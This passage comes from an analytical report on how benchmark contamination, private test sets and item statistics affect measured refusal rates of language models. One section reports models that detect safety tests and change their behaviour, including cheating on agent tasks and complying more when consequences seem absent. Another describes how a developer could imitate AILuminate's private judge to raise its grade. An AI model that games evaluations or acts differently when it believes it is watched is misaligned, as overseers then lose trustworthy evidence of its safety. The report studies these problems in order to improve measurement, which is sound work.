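However, models can respond inconsistently to paraphrases even without contamination. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) generated five paraphrases of each of 2,000 harmless prompts from over-refusal datasets. They found that models sometimes accepted one phrasing but refused a close equivalent. The models ran at temperature 0, so random word choice shouldn't explain the difference. Some paraphrases may have changed the meaning, though, because the similarity filter was fairly loose.

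An evaluator should look at the direction of the changes as well as their number. Suppose a model refuses only one version, the original or the paraphrase, for 30 of 200 prompts. If wording had only random effects, the model would refuse the original in about 15 of those 30 pairs. The probability that it would refuse the original in 24 or more by chance is about 1 in 1,400.

If a model refuses published benchmark prompts more often than paraphrases of them, that does not show that it trained on the published wording. The paraphrases may sound less alarming, and Golchin and Wetter found that removing alarming language makes chat models refuse far less. To check for this, the evaluator could run the same pairs on a model that predates the benchmark.

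A model that passes a paraphrase test may still be contaminated. If refusal training generalizes to paraphrases, as training on murder mysteries did in Spiesberger and colleagues' experiments, the model will refuse both the original prompts and the paraphrases, and its score will overstate how often it refuses other kinds of requests.

### Comparing with an older model

An older model that was finished before the public set appeared gives some idea of how much harder the new prompts are. Suppose the older model refuses 85% of public prompts and 75% of new ones, while the suspect model refuses 98% and 80%. The older model's gap is 10 points and the suspect's is 18, so the excess gap is 8 points.

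This subtraction assumes that the harder prompts lower every model's refusal rate by the same number of points, which can't be true near 100%. If the suspect model refused 95% of the new prompts, an extra 10 points on the public ones would take it to 105%. Even if it had trained on every public prompt and refused them all, its gap would be 5 points and its excess gap −5, so the most careful models would always look uncontaminated.

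Log-odds avoid this ceiling. If a model refuses a share *p* of prompts, then

log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

which is 0 at 50% and rises without limit as *p* approaches 100%.

| Model | Public prompts | New prompts | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect | 98% | 80% | 18 | 2.51 |
| Older | 85% | 75% | 10 | 0.64 |
| Excess | | | 8 | 1.87 |

The older model's odds of refusing are 1.9 times as high on public prompts as on new ones, while the suspect model's are 12.25 times as high. If the suspect model's odds had also been 1.9 times as high, it would have refused about 88% of the public prompts. It actually refused 98%, an excess of about 10 points, which is slightly more than simple subtraction gave.

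Whether the result is significant can depend on the choice of scale. With 200 prompts in each set and independent errors, 8 points is about 1.6 standard errors from zero, which could easily be chance, while the excess of 1.87 in log-odds is about 3.2. But the log-odds excess depends heavily on the four public prompts that the suspect answered. If the suspect had answered only two, the ratio between the two models' odds ratios would double, from 6.5 to 13.

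Using several older models makes the comparison less dependent on the scale. With enough of them, an evaluator can estimate the public score that usually goes with a given score on the new prompts. ConStat, a statistical method from 2024, does this for benchmarks in general. It defines contamination as performance that doesn't carry over to comparable tests, whatever the training data contained, so it can detect inflated scores that a search for copied text would miss.

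All such comparisons require reference models that are otherwise similar to the suspected model. On *AgentHarm*, for example, Claude 3 Opus would have an excess gap of nearly 19 points if GPT-4o were the reference, although neither model could have trained on the tasks. An older model from the same developer would be a better reference, but the developer may have changed its policy since.

### Adding test items on purpose

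Researchers who control the training data can avoid most of these problems by adding test items themselves. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* with MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. They pretrained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on web text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the 5,000 MATH test problems and their solutions.

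With up to 10 copies of the problems in the training data, scores stayed near those of clean models, but they rose sharply at around 100 copies. Rewording the problems or changing the numbers brought scores back down to almost zero, so the models had memorised the text without learning any mathematics.

The contamination in these experiments was heavy. The test set has about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies made up about 2% of the largest model's training text. The models were also too small to solve competition problems except from memory. This may be why the result differs from that of Spiesberger and colleagues, whose larger models could already reason and did benefit from rewritten problems.

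Schaeffer and colleagues found that further training on fresh text undid some of the effect of contamination. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems improved predictions of the test solutions for models that had seen fewer than 10 copies of them, but worsened predictions for models that had seen more. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1, which makes word choice more random, roughly halved scores at low contamination but cut them by a factor of up to 40 at high contamination, because one wrong word could stop the model from reproducing a long memorised solution.

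A refusal is probably easier to memorise and reproduce without error than a MATH solution, because it can be one short sentence that works for every prompt. Refusal training also comes near the end of a model's training, so there is less later data to dilute it. The large number of copies needed to inflate a MATH score is therefore a poor guide to how many would inflate a refusal score.

*Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer* (2026) describes a controlled experiment that fine-tuned models from three families on descriptions of evaluations instead of the test prompts. The training data was about 106 million tokens of synthetic documents describing seven typical features of evaluations. The models then scored safer on safety benchmarks. If this holds for real documents, papers about a benchmark could raise a model's scores even after a developer had removed every prompt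 from the training data.

A refusal version of the MATH experiment would start with harmful prompts that no model has seen. Researchers would split them at random, add half to an ordinary safety-training mix in varying numbers of copies, and test on both halves. They would also need a third set of harmful prompts from another source, to check whether the model had learned to recognise harm or only the style of the prompts, and an over-refusal test, to check whether it had started refusing everything.

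### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is especially hard to separate from contamination because both are more common in newer models. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested. OpenAI also found that o3 and later models reasoned more about their situation as reinforcement learning for capabilities continued.

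In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) measured how often Olmo 3 mentioned in its reasoning that it was being tested. On the refusal benchmarks SORRY-Bench and StrongREJECT, the rate was similar after the first two stages of post-training and much higher after reinforcement learning. A newer model with more reinforcement learning could therefore have a larger gap than an older one even if no prompts had leaked.

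Well-known prompts could make a test easier for a model to recognise. Papers and web pages print these prompts next to the benchmark's name, so a model might learn in pretraining that they come from safety tests. The style of the prompts may also be enough for a model to recognise a test. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B to separate test prompts from real use, and the classifiers correctly identified existing safety evaluations as tests.

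Neo Research, a lab in Singapore, tested Chinese models on a well-known scenario, originally developed by Anthropic, in which a model's goals or continued operation are under threat. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the models' awareness of being tested had risen from near zero within months, and that Claude 4.5 Opus scored nearly 80%. Kimi K2.6 scored 60% (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*), and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 17% (*Evaluating AI That Outgrows Our Tests*, an event announcement). The scenario is popular enough that some of these models may have been trained on text about it, so the scores could partly reflect contamination.

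Recognising a test doesn't always make a model more cautious. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) found that models refused more often when their responses mentioned a test, but this is only a correlation. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites conflicting experiments. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that mentions of a test had little causal effect on the answers of open reasoning models, whereas Schoen and colleagues found that reasoning about being tested made models take fewer covert actions. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* reports that some models instead comply more readily with harmful requests when real consequences seem absent.

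A model's belief about what a test measures may affect its results more than knowing that it is being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models working as agents in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured improved its results, and giving it a false purpose for the test made them worse.

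A newer model may be more sensitive to being told that a task is part of a benchmark. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, which it calls very tentative, that added one line describing a task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating on the task from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The line also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so this doesn't necessarily conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's result.

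Suppressing test awareness inside a model can change refusals directly, so it may not reliably measure how awareness affects them. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues found the internal units in QwQ-32B most associated with mentions of a test and held 30,000 of them at their usual levels. On SORRY-Bench questions where the model didn't mention a test with or without this change, its refusal rate fell from 56.5% to 46.4%. Holding random units steady lowered it only to 54.5%.

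Across the whole benchmark, the drop in mentions of a test explained only 4% to 10% of the fall in refusals. About half of the fall came from the units' direct contribution to refusing, and unspoken awareness could account for at most 39% to 47%. An evaluator who suppressed these units and attributed the whole fall to evaluation awareness would overestimate its effect at least twofold.

Counting how often a model mentions a test isn't a safe alternative. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to show a harmless coding habit more often in test-like settings. For one model, they removed every detected mention of a test from its reasoning, and it still showed the habit 7 points more often in those settings.

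## How much of the gain between model generations could be inflation?

If a newer model was trained on more of a test than its predecessor, a small real gain can look three times its size, and a decline can look like progress. It is hard to say how often this has happened, because developers keep changing the tests they report, and outside evaluators with unseen prompts have mostly compared rival models rather than successive generations of the same one.

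### Three generations of one chatbot

Suppose exposure in training makes a model refuse a share *m* of the test prompts every time, and the model refuses the rest at its true rate *t*. Its score is then

score = *m* + (1 − *m*)*t*

The bookseller releases three generations of the chatbot and tests each one on the same public list of spoiler requests. The first generation predates the list. The training data for the second includes half of the list, and the training data for the third includes 80%.

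| Generation | Exposed share, *m* | True refusal rate, *t* | Published score | True violation rate | Published violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 80% | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| Second | 0.5 | 84% | 92% | 16% | 8% |
| Third | 0.8 | 80% | 96% | 20% | 4% |

The second generation improved by 4 points, but its published score rose by 12. The third lost those 4 points, yet its published score still rose. A customer who saw only the published scores would think the chatbot had become steadily safer, even though the third generation gives away as many endings as the first.

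The exaggeration looks larger when results are stated as violation rates. Between the first two generations, the true violation rate fell from 20% to 16%, a reduction of 20%, while the published rate fell from 20% to 8%, a reduction of 60%. The published rate fell further because exposure multiplies the violation rate by 1 − *m*, which is 0.5 here. The real improvement multiplied the rate by 0.8, so the two effects together multiplied it by 0.4.

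In percentage points, inflation is *m*(1 − *t*), so it cannot exceed the true violation rate. The proportional change has no such limit. If a model has learned to refuse 90% of the prompts on a list, its published violation rate will be a tenth of the true rate, whatever that is.

Models with very different true refusal rates can therefore all score near 100%. A model that scores 99% has a true refusal rate of 98% if it was exposed to half the prompts, 95% if it was exposed to 80% of them, and 90% if it was exposed to 90%.

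The formula is crude. Exposure may make a refusal more likely without guaranteeing it, and Aithos's study of an insider-trading scenario suggests that exposure could sometimes make a model behave worse. The formula also ignores checkpoints that score well by chance and lenient judges, both of which can inflate a gain without any exposure. Training on public prompts can also raise *t* itself, in which case part of the gain is real.

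### What a private set would recover

Suppose the bookseller had drawn a second list from the same pool and kept it as a held-out set. Apart from sampling error, the three generations would score 80%, 84% and 80% on it. The exposed share would follow from the two scores:

*m* = (public score − private score) / (1 − private score)

For the second generation this gives (0.92 − 0.84) / 0.16, or 0.5.

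The private list need not be exactly as hard as the public one if the bookseller only wants to know how much the chatbot improved. If it were 10 points harder for every generation, the scores would be 70%, 74% and 70%, and the changes would still be 4 points up and 4 points down. But the estimate of *m* would be badly wrong, because it would put the exposed share at a third for the first generation, which had no exposure.

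Three other assumptions matter more. The private prompts have to remain unseen through all three generations. The judge and settings have to stay the same, which means rerunning the old chatbot instead of copying its score from an old report. The training data also has to come from a different source than the two lists, or both scores could be inflated.

Sampling error is a problem too, because real gains between generations can be small. If each generation answers a different list of 400 prompts, a change from 80% to 84% is only about 1.5 standard errors. If both answer the same 400 prompts and get different verdicts on 12% of them, the same change is about 2.3 standard errors. An evaluator who wants to detect a change of this size should reuse the prompts, but each reuse increases the risk that they leak.

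### What developers have published

Ideally, each developer would have run every generation on the same public set, but according to *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), developers who reported safety results at all used a narrow set of benchmarks that varied from one developer to the next. *HELM Safety* compared 24 models on five benchmarks. Claude 3 Sonnet had published results on three of them, including XSTest but not HarmBench.

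OpenAI's system cards, the reports that accompany its models, allow a partial comparison. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) treats GPT-5's fast model as the successor to GPT-4o and its reasoning model as the successor to o3. It gives scores for all four on an adaptation of StrongREJECT. The older models' scores come from their latest versions, not from earlier reports.

| Kind of request | GPT-4o | GPT-5, fast | o3 | GPT-5, reasoning |
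|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 93.7% | 93.4% | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| Violence | 95.5% | 94.8% | 99.2% | 99.9% |
| Abuse, disinformation and hate | 98.1% | 97.8% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| Sexual content | 96.1% | 96.7% | 99.1% | 99.5% |

These figures are the shares of replies that didn't break OpenAI's policy, not refusal rates. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give a safe partial answer in some cases where o3 would have refused, so refusal rates could have fallen even as replies became safer.

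The fast model made no clear progress, scoring slightly lower than GPT-4o on three of the four kinds of request. The reasoning model's scores rose by between 0.4 and 1 point, which cut the violation rate by 44% to 88%. OpenAI's more modest description, that the two models are generally "on par", seems right. For non-violent crime, a fall in violations from 1.5% to 0.5% would take about 800 prompts to reach two standard errors, and exposure to two thirds of the prompts could produce the whole fall.

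OpenAI inserts known jailbreaks into requests from its own refusal test instead of using the public StrongREJECT requests, so exposure here would mostly mean exposure to the jailbreaks. A model that had learned to refuse any request containing one of those jailbreaks would score very well, however it responded to new ones.

### When the tests ran out

By August 2025 OpenAI's standard refusal test was saturated. According to the GPT-5 card, it "no longer provides a useful signal" of small changes in safety, and OpenAI planned to stop publishing it. OpenAI replaced it with a set of longer, harder conversations representative of what users send.

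Results on the harder test were more mixed. GPT-5's fast model did significantly better than GPT-4o on requests for illicit advice but significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation. OpenAI's reviewers judged the sexual exploitation violations to be of low severity.

OpenAI built the new test in a way that should have favoured the newer model. Its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, says that the test centres on cases that existing models handled badly. Such a test can show a gain when safety hasn't improved. Suppose two chatbots each give away the ending on 50 of 1,000 requests, and 25 of those requests are the same. A test made only of the older chatbot's 50 failures would give the older one 0% and the newer one 50%, although neither is safer. GPT-4o was presumably among the models whose failures shaped OpenAI's test. If so, the categories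 where GPT-5 did worse are fairly good evidence that it hadn't improved in every area.

For GPT-5.2's card, OpenAI also removed the examples from its StrongREJECT adaptation on which all its models, including GPT-4o, were consistently safe, because the test was otherwise "highly saturated". This makes differences between models easier to see, but the new scores can't be compared with those in earlier cards. If every model were always safe on 90% of the prompts, removing those prompts would multiply each model's violation rate by ten. On the filtered version, GPT-5.2's reasoning model did better than its predecessor, while its fast model did worse than GPT-5.1's. OpenAI attributed some of the fast model's errors to the judge and the rest to a real regression on some requests for illicit help.

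The same card includes an example of same-source testing. Both models scored close to perfect on two prompt injection tests, but OpenAI states that the tests were "splits of the data we used for training" and so don't show how the models handle new attacks. Prompt injection is different from a harmful user request, but few developers plainly disclose this kind of overlap for any safety test. For its cyber safety test, OpenAI used data that didn't overlap with the training set, and GPT-5.2's reasoning model still improved significantly on both GPT-5.1 and GPT-5. That is better evidence of a real gain, although the test data could still have come from the same source as the training data.

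The largest reported jump came in 2026. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share not refused fell from 41% to 8.5%, a 79% reduction. Exposure could explain all of this only if Astra had learned to refuse 79% of the prompts and was no better than Sol on the others. OpenAI credits new training techniques, which seem a likelier explanation for most of the jump. But developers use their own tests to guide their work, so some of the gain may come from tuning against the metric.

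OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra also reports that the model was safer than GPT-5.6 Sol on requests from real use and from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and that it made fewer needless refusals. The drop in needless refusals is more informative than the safety gain, because a model that had merely learned to react to alarming words would probably have refused needlessly more often.

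Outside OpenAI's reports, the familiar public sets have little left to measure. Stanford AIMS's database, which holds 81 models' replies to the HarmBench requests (Mazeika et al.) and the XSTest questions (Röttger et al.), marks both sets as saturated. The evaluators sent the HarmBench requests directly, without the attacks that the original benchmark adds, so saturation there means only that models no longer differ much on plain requests.

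### Gray Swan's private tests

Gray Swan, a security company that grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University, tests new models on prompts it keeps private so that they stay out of training data. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 54 models on each of two misuse tests, one for chemical weapons and one for biological weapons. Both measure how often a single jailbreak attempt succeeds.

| Model, November 2026 | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
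|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

An attempt at chemical misuse was about four times as likely to succeed against Gemini 4 Neon as against GPT-6.2 Astra. These models are contemporaries, however, so the comparison shows only which developer was ahead that month. To see whether either developer had improved, we'd need their previous models' scores on the same items.

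A low success rate per attempt also doesn't mean a determined attacker will fail. If attempts were independent, 50 attempts would break GPT-6.2 Astra's chemical safeguards about half the time and Gemini 4 Neon's about 95% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that resists one version of a request tends to resist the next.

*首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (凤凰网科技, 2026) describes a safety test of AI agents published in December 2026 by Arena, a company best known for ranking chatbots by users' votes. Arena picked 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations and ran each one five times on 15 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models complied in about 15% of runs. They complied at least once in five runs for 28.8% of requests, compared with the roughly 56% expected if the runs had been independent.

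Arena's results contrast with those on the saturated public sets. On requests that came from no existing benchmark, compliance ranged from 3.6% of runs for Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. The difference from public scores shouldn't be called inflation, because Arena tested the models as agents with tools and hasn't yet tested GPT, Claude or Gemini models this way. This was also Arena's first such ranking, so there is no earlier generation to compare.

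Gray Swan has a commercial interest in its figures. In *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab*, Link (2026) announced that the company had raised $40 million and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta use its platform. It sells products that block attacks and test for them, so high attack success rates are good advertising. It also has reason to stay on good terms with the developers it ranks. Its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board of directors (OpenAI, 2024), and two OpenAI models lead the table above. None of this shows that the results are wrong, and the tracker has a published independence policy.

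Even private items may be familiar to a model. According to Link, developers already use Gray Swan's benchmarks in their safety checks before release. If those checks include attacks similar to the tracker's, a developer could tune a model against Gray Swan's style of attack without seeing the tracker's prompts. Gray Swan's customers would then have an advantage over other developers, and from one model to the next, their tracker scores could improve faster than their resistance to attackers in general.

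### What repeated expert attacks found

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has the best public evidence that some safeguards really improved. Its testers pose as attackers and look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many harmful requests. Because they don't use a fixed list of prompts, a model can't do well by having memorised a benchmark.

AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* on 18 December 2025 (*Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*, 2025). The report compares two leading systems released six months apart, both with safeguards against biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first, using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the second took over 7 hours and a new attack, roughly 40 times as much effort.

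Exposure to test prompts can't explain this large gain, but it isn't quite a gain in refusal between model generations. AISI doesn't identify the systems, so they may come from different developers. Each figure also comes from a single search, and luck could easily change the time needed to find a weakness by several hours. More importantly, AISI attributes this kind of progress partly to new safeguards outside the model, such as monitors that check conversations in real time. A developer could get much of the benefit by adding a monitor to last year's model, without making the model itself refuse more often.

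The progress was also uneven. AISI found much less of it in open-weight models, at some developers, and outside biological misuse. AISI broke every system it tested, and the successful attacks got answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

AISI also checked whether more capable models resist attacks better. It compared scores on GPQA, a test of scientific knowledge, with how often attacks from a public competition succeeded. The *R*² was 0.097, so GPQA scores accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness. Public refusal scores tend to rise with each release, but AISI's result suggests that more capable models are safer mainly where a developer has worked on safety.

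Later tests support the same conclusion. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks four leading models by what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak them reliably. Two resisted attack and two were cheap to jailbreak, and the costs differed by a factor of more than a hundred. Penligent, a security vendor, reports that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 describes AISI breaking the model's cyber safeguards in every round of pre-launch testing, sometimes within hours. OpenAI says it fixed the specific attacks before release, though AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

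### Whether public and new tests rank models alike

If the models that lead on public safety prompts also lead on new ones, that might suggest contamination hasn't mattered much. On 1 December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a ranking that uses both. Its Safety Index covers 56 models and combines versions of four public evaluations (FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench) with a new one, AA-Safety-Adversarial. The score rewards both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, with more weight on refusing.

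The index can't settle the question because it merges all five tests into a single number. A model could lead with strong results on the four public tests and a middling result on the new one, or the reverse.

It is also unclear whether the new test counts as unseen. Artificial Analysis says it developed the test but does not call it private. In *AI Model Evaluations*, a list of its tests, it does call AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, private. Even if the new test's prompts are private, it checks whether refusals hold under "common adversarial techniques", which developers are most likely to have trained against. FORTRESS may offer a cleaner comparison because its creator, Scale AI, keeps a private set of prompts alongside the public ones to guard against contamination.

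Agreement between the rankings would not rule out inflated scores. Suppose three models have true refusal rates of 70%, 80% and 90%, and each has learned to refuse half of the prompts on a public list. They score 85%, 90% and 95% on it. The order is correct, but the weakest model's score is 15 points too high. The rankings disagree only when exposure is uneven. If the weakest model had learned to refuse 80% of the list and the strongest had seen none of it, the weakest would score 94% and the strongest 90%.

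If every developer's models are exposed to more of a benchmark's material in training as the benchmark ages, models released in the same month could be ranked correctly even though most of the gain since the previous year was inflation.

Tests also agree for reasons unrelated to contamination. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed the results of 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and found that the benchmarks were strongly correlated. Three factors explained most of the differences between models, and one of them was how strictly a model refuses. A strict model will tend to do well on both old and new refusal tests, whether or not it was trained on the old ones.

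### Two readings of the record

One reading is that the gains are largely real. AISI's testers needed far more effort against the later of the two systems they tested, and they weren't using prompts that a model could have memorised. GPT-5.2 improved on cyber data kept apart from its training set, and GPT-6 Astra became safer on requests from real use while refusing fewer harmless ones. When OpenAI's tests saturated, the company replaced them with harder ones instead of continuing to report scores of 99%. There is also little room for inflation in percentage points, because the reasoning models were already above 98% on the StrongREJECT adaptation.

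The other reading is that the public record can't show how large the gains are. Almost every figure for successive generations comes from a developer's own test, and the tests changed just as the scores became hard to improve. The outside evidence covers different systems, different attacks or a single month. A claim that violations fell by two thirds is especially fragile. When scores are near 100%, a drop that size can come from a handful of prompts, and the real drop is smaller or zero if the newer model has seen more of the test.

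These readings conflict less than they seem to, since one is mainly about whether models improved and the other about by how much. The AISI result is hard to explain without some real improvement in the best-defended systems, at least against biological misuse. But nothing published gives a comparable figure for ordinary harmful requests, which make up most of the public refusal sets, and GPT-5's fast model did worse than the previous generation on some of them.

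Existing methods could supply the missing measurement. OpenAI reran GPT-4o and o3 when it tested GPT-5, and an outside evaluator could do the same with unseen prompts while the older models remain available. Once a developer withdraws a model, nobody outside the company can measure its true refusal rate, and its published score becomes the only baseline for judging later models.

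## How do private held-out test sets work?

A private test set prevents a developer from training on its prompts and limits how much they can tune a model to the test. Hiding the prompts from the public only partly achieves this, because the developer may still have the prompts or use the test scores to choose between versions of a model.

### Who holds the prompts

Developers' own test sets are private but usually not held out. For example, Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 gave rates of violations and false refusals on internal benchmarks whose prompts Meta didn't publish. Other companies couldn't train on those prompts, but Meta's staff could use the scores to guide development. OpenAI's in-house cyber jailbreaks, which it used to test GPT-6 Astra in 2026, have the same weakness. A developer could fix this by giving the prompts to a separate team that tests each model once, after training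 ends, but outsiders would have to trust that it had done so.

An outside evaluator's test set is held out as long as the developer never gets the prompts. Keeping them secret is harder than keeping an exam for people secret. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues point out that students remember little of an exam, whereas an evaluator who tests a model on its developer's servers has to send every prompt in full, and the developer could log them. Google DeepMind (2026) has tried a method that hides the prompts from the developer and the model from the evaluator.

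A government body can also hold the prompts. Truong and colleagues give the example of face recognition, where the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tests every company's algorithm on the same secret data and often keeps the data secret afterwards. The closest equivalent for refusals is the UK AI Security Institute's search for universal jailbreaks. This approach leaves no list of prompts that could leak, but it makes results harder to compare from year to year.

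Some economic theory supports hiding test content. Truong and colleagues cite a result by Braverman and Garg that an evaluation needs some randomness to best balance accurate verdicts against effort wasted on gaming them. A hidden set that changes between tests supplies that randomness, because developers can't predict their scores exactly. Other economic models support openness if the effort spent on a test produces real improvement, as training on public harmful prompts sometimes does.

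### AILuminate's practice and official tests

AILuminate is a well-documented example of a safety test with a private set, and it has separate practice and official prompts. MLCommons commissioned the prompts from three suppliers. According to *AILuminate*, the prompts imitate users who ask openly for something harmful and users who know a little about AI safety and add a misleading excuse. The prompts don't imitate expert attackers, so a good grade is weak evidence that a model resists sophisticated jailbreaks.

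MLCommons offers four versions of the test:

| Test | Prompts | Judge | What the developer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | 1,200 practice prompts, free to download | Open model such as Llama Guard | Verdict on each prompt |
| Offline practice | 12,000 practice prompts | Open model such as Llama Guard | Verdict on each prompt |
| Online practice | 12,000 prompts under the practice licence | MLCommons' private judge | Verdict on each prompt |
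| Official | 12,000 confidential prompts | MLCommons' private judge | Grades only |

MLCommons often calls the practice prompts public, but anyone who wants more than the 1,200 demo prompts has to ask for them.

MLCommons doesn't disclose which models its private judge uses or how it combines their verdicts. A developer who had the judge could run it on every reply and replace any it marked as a violation. The system would then get a perfect score even if it still gave some unsafe replies.

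MLCommons grades a system by comparing its violation rate with a reference rate, which is the higher of the rates for the two safest small open models it has tested. A system earns "Very Good" if its rate is at most half the reference, "Good" up to 1.5 times, "Fair" up to three times and "Poor" beyond that. "Excellent" instead has a fixed threshold of 0.1%, or 12 violations in 12,000 prompts. MLCommons concedes that a useless system could get a good grade.

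MLCommons uses rules as well as secrecy to discourage gaming. It bars developers from tuning a system to selectively refuse the benchmark's topics, and may permanently ban those who break the rules. MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* also forbid anyone to publish practice results. This prevents developers from advertising scores on prompts they may have trained on, but also from publishing the gap between their practice and official scores. The technical paper doesn't report this gap either, because it leaves out all results.

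### What a developer can learn from the online practice test

MLCommons describes the online practice test as using "a large (approximately 50%) random subset" of the full prompt set. This probably means the practice half of the 24,000 prompts. The online practice test has 12,000 prompts and the same licence as the offline practice test, and MLCommons says in its FAQ that the practice and official sets don't overlap. If the subset were instead half of the official prompts, developers could see verdicts on much of the private test before taking it.

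The documentation is also inconsistent about the demo prompts. One page describes them as a sample of the official test, but two others describe them as coming from the practice set, which makes much more sense. MLCommons' overview of the benchmark still lists 12,000 practice and 12,000 private prompts per language but doesn't mention the online practice test, so it's unclear whether developers can still use that test.

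If the online test uses only practice prompts, it reveals little about the official prompts but much more about the private judge. Each run gives a developer 12,000 of the judge's verdicts, which could be used to train an imitation of it. Suppose a system gives violating replies to 2% of prompts and the reference does so for 1%, which earns the system a "Fair". If the imitation catches 80% of the system's violating replies and the system refuses instead, its rate falls to 0.4%, which earns a "Very Good".

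Much of that gain would be real if the developer also ran the filter for ordinary users. But the filter would mainly remove violations that the official judge detects and leave the ones it misses, so the score would improve more than safety did. This effect is probably small for AILuminate, because MLCommons designed the judge to pass few harmful replies, accepting that it would fail many harmless ones.

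The official test gives a developer an overall grade and a grade for each of the 12 hazards, each with five possible values. Together, these grades contain at most about as much information as 30 yes-or-no answers, compared with up to 12,000 from a practice run.

MLCommons asks developers to get in touch if their practice and official grades differ a lot. A large difference could be a sign of training on the practice prompts.

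### How a private set wears out

A private set can lose its value even if nobody leaks a prompt. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe the example of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles with a private part that competition entrants never saw. Over four years, entrants ran about 10,000 evaluations on the private part, and the benchmark's makers now suspect that entrants' methods have overfitted to it. Each score revealed a little about the puzzles, as happens whenever developers test repeatedly on one set.

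Prompts also stop being useful when models improve. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) examined individual questions in a general knowledge benchmark and found that many no longer challenged the 72 models released after June 2024. Refusal prompts become outdated in the same way, but the evaluator still pays to send the outdated ones and risks exposing them.

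### Finding worn-out prompts

Item response theory, a branch of exam statistics, can show which prompts have worn out. It places models and prompts on one scale. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use a version in which the chance that a model refuses a harmful prompt is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the model's general tendency to refuse harmful requests, and *b* is the prompt's difficulty, the value of *θ* at which a model refuses it half the time. The prompt's discrimination, *a*, describes how sharply the chance of refusal rises around that point.

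Suppose the bookseller's private test includes a blunt request, "Tell me who took the necklace in *The Glass Orchard*", with *b* = −3 and *a* = 1. It also includes a sly one, "My book club meets tonight, so which character should I accuse?", with *b* = 1 and *a* = 2. Three chatbots of increasing caution would refuse them at these rates:

| Chatbot's tendency to refuse, *θ* | Blunt request | Sly request |
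|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 12% |
| 2 | 99% | 88% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 99.8% |

The blunt request hardly distinguishes the chatbots. The sly request easily separates the least cautious chatbot from the other two, but it would be little use for comparing chatbots that are all near *θ* = 4. The information a prompt provides is *a*²P(1 − P), which for the sly request is 0.42 at *θ* = 2 and 0.01 at *θ* = 4. The bookseller would need about 43 such prompts to learn as much about the most cautious chatbot as one prompt provides about the middle one.

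These statistics also help keep prompts secret. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten prompts, chosen one at a time to suit the model, were enough to estimate its full score on several benchmarks. An evaluator could then expose ten prompts instead of 500. The evaluator can also vary the selection, because the estimates of *θ* stay on the same scale even when models answer different prompts.

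The method needs results from many models, though. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had up to 192, which they randomly split into halves to check their estimates. The 25 AdvBench prompts that seemed to discriminate best in one half kept only 28% of that discrimination in the other, or 68% after a correction for small samples. MLCommons had published AILuminate results for 13 systems when it released its demo prompts. Statistics for individual prompts from so few systems would be mostly noise.

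Item response theory might also help detect leaks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for models that failed easy prompts but passed hard ones. To create test cases, they instructed models to be especially cautious on only some prompts. The method caught at least 80% of these cases while flagging 10% of ordinary models. A model that had trained on some of the hard prompts could show a similar pattern, but the researchers didn't test for contamination.

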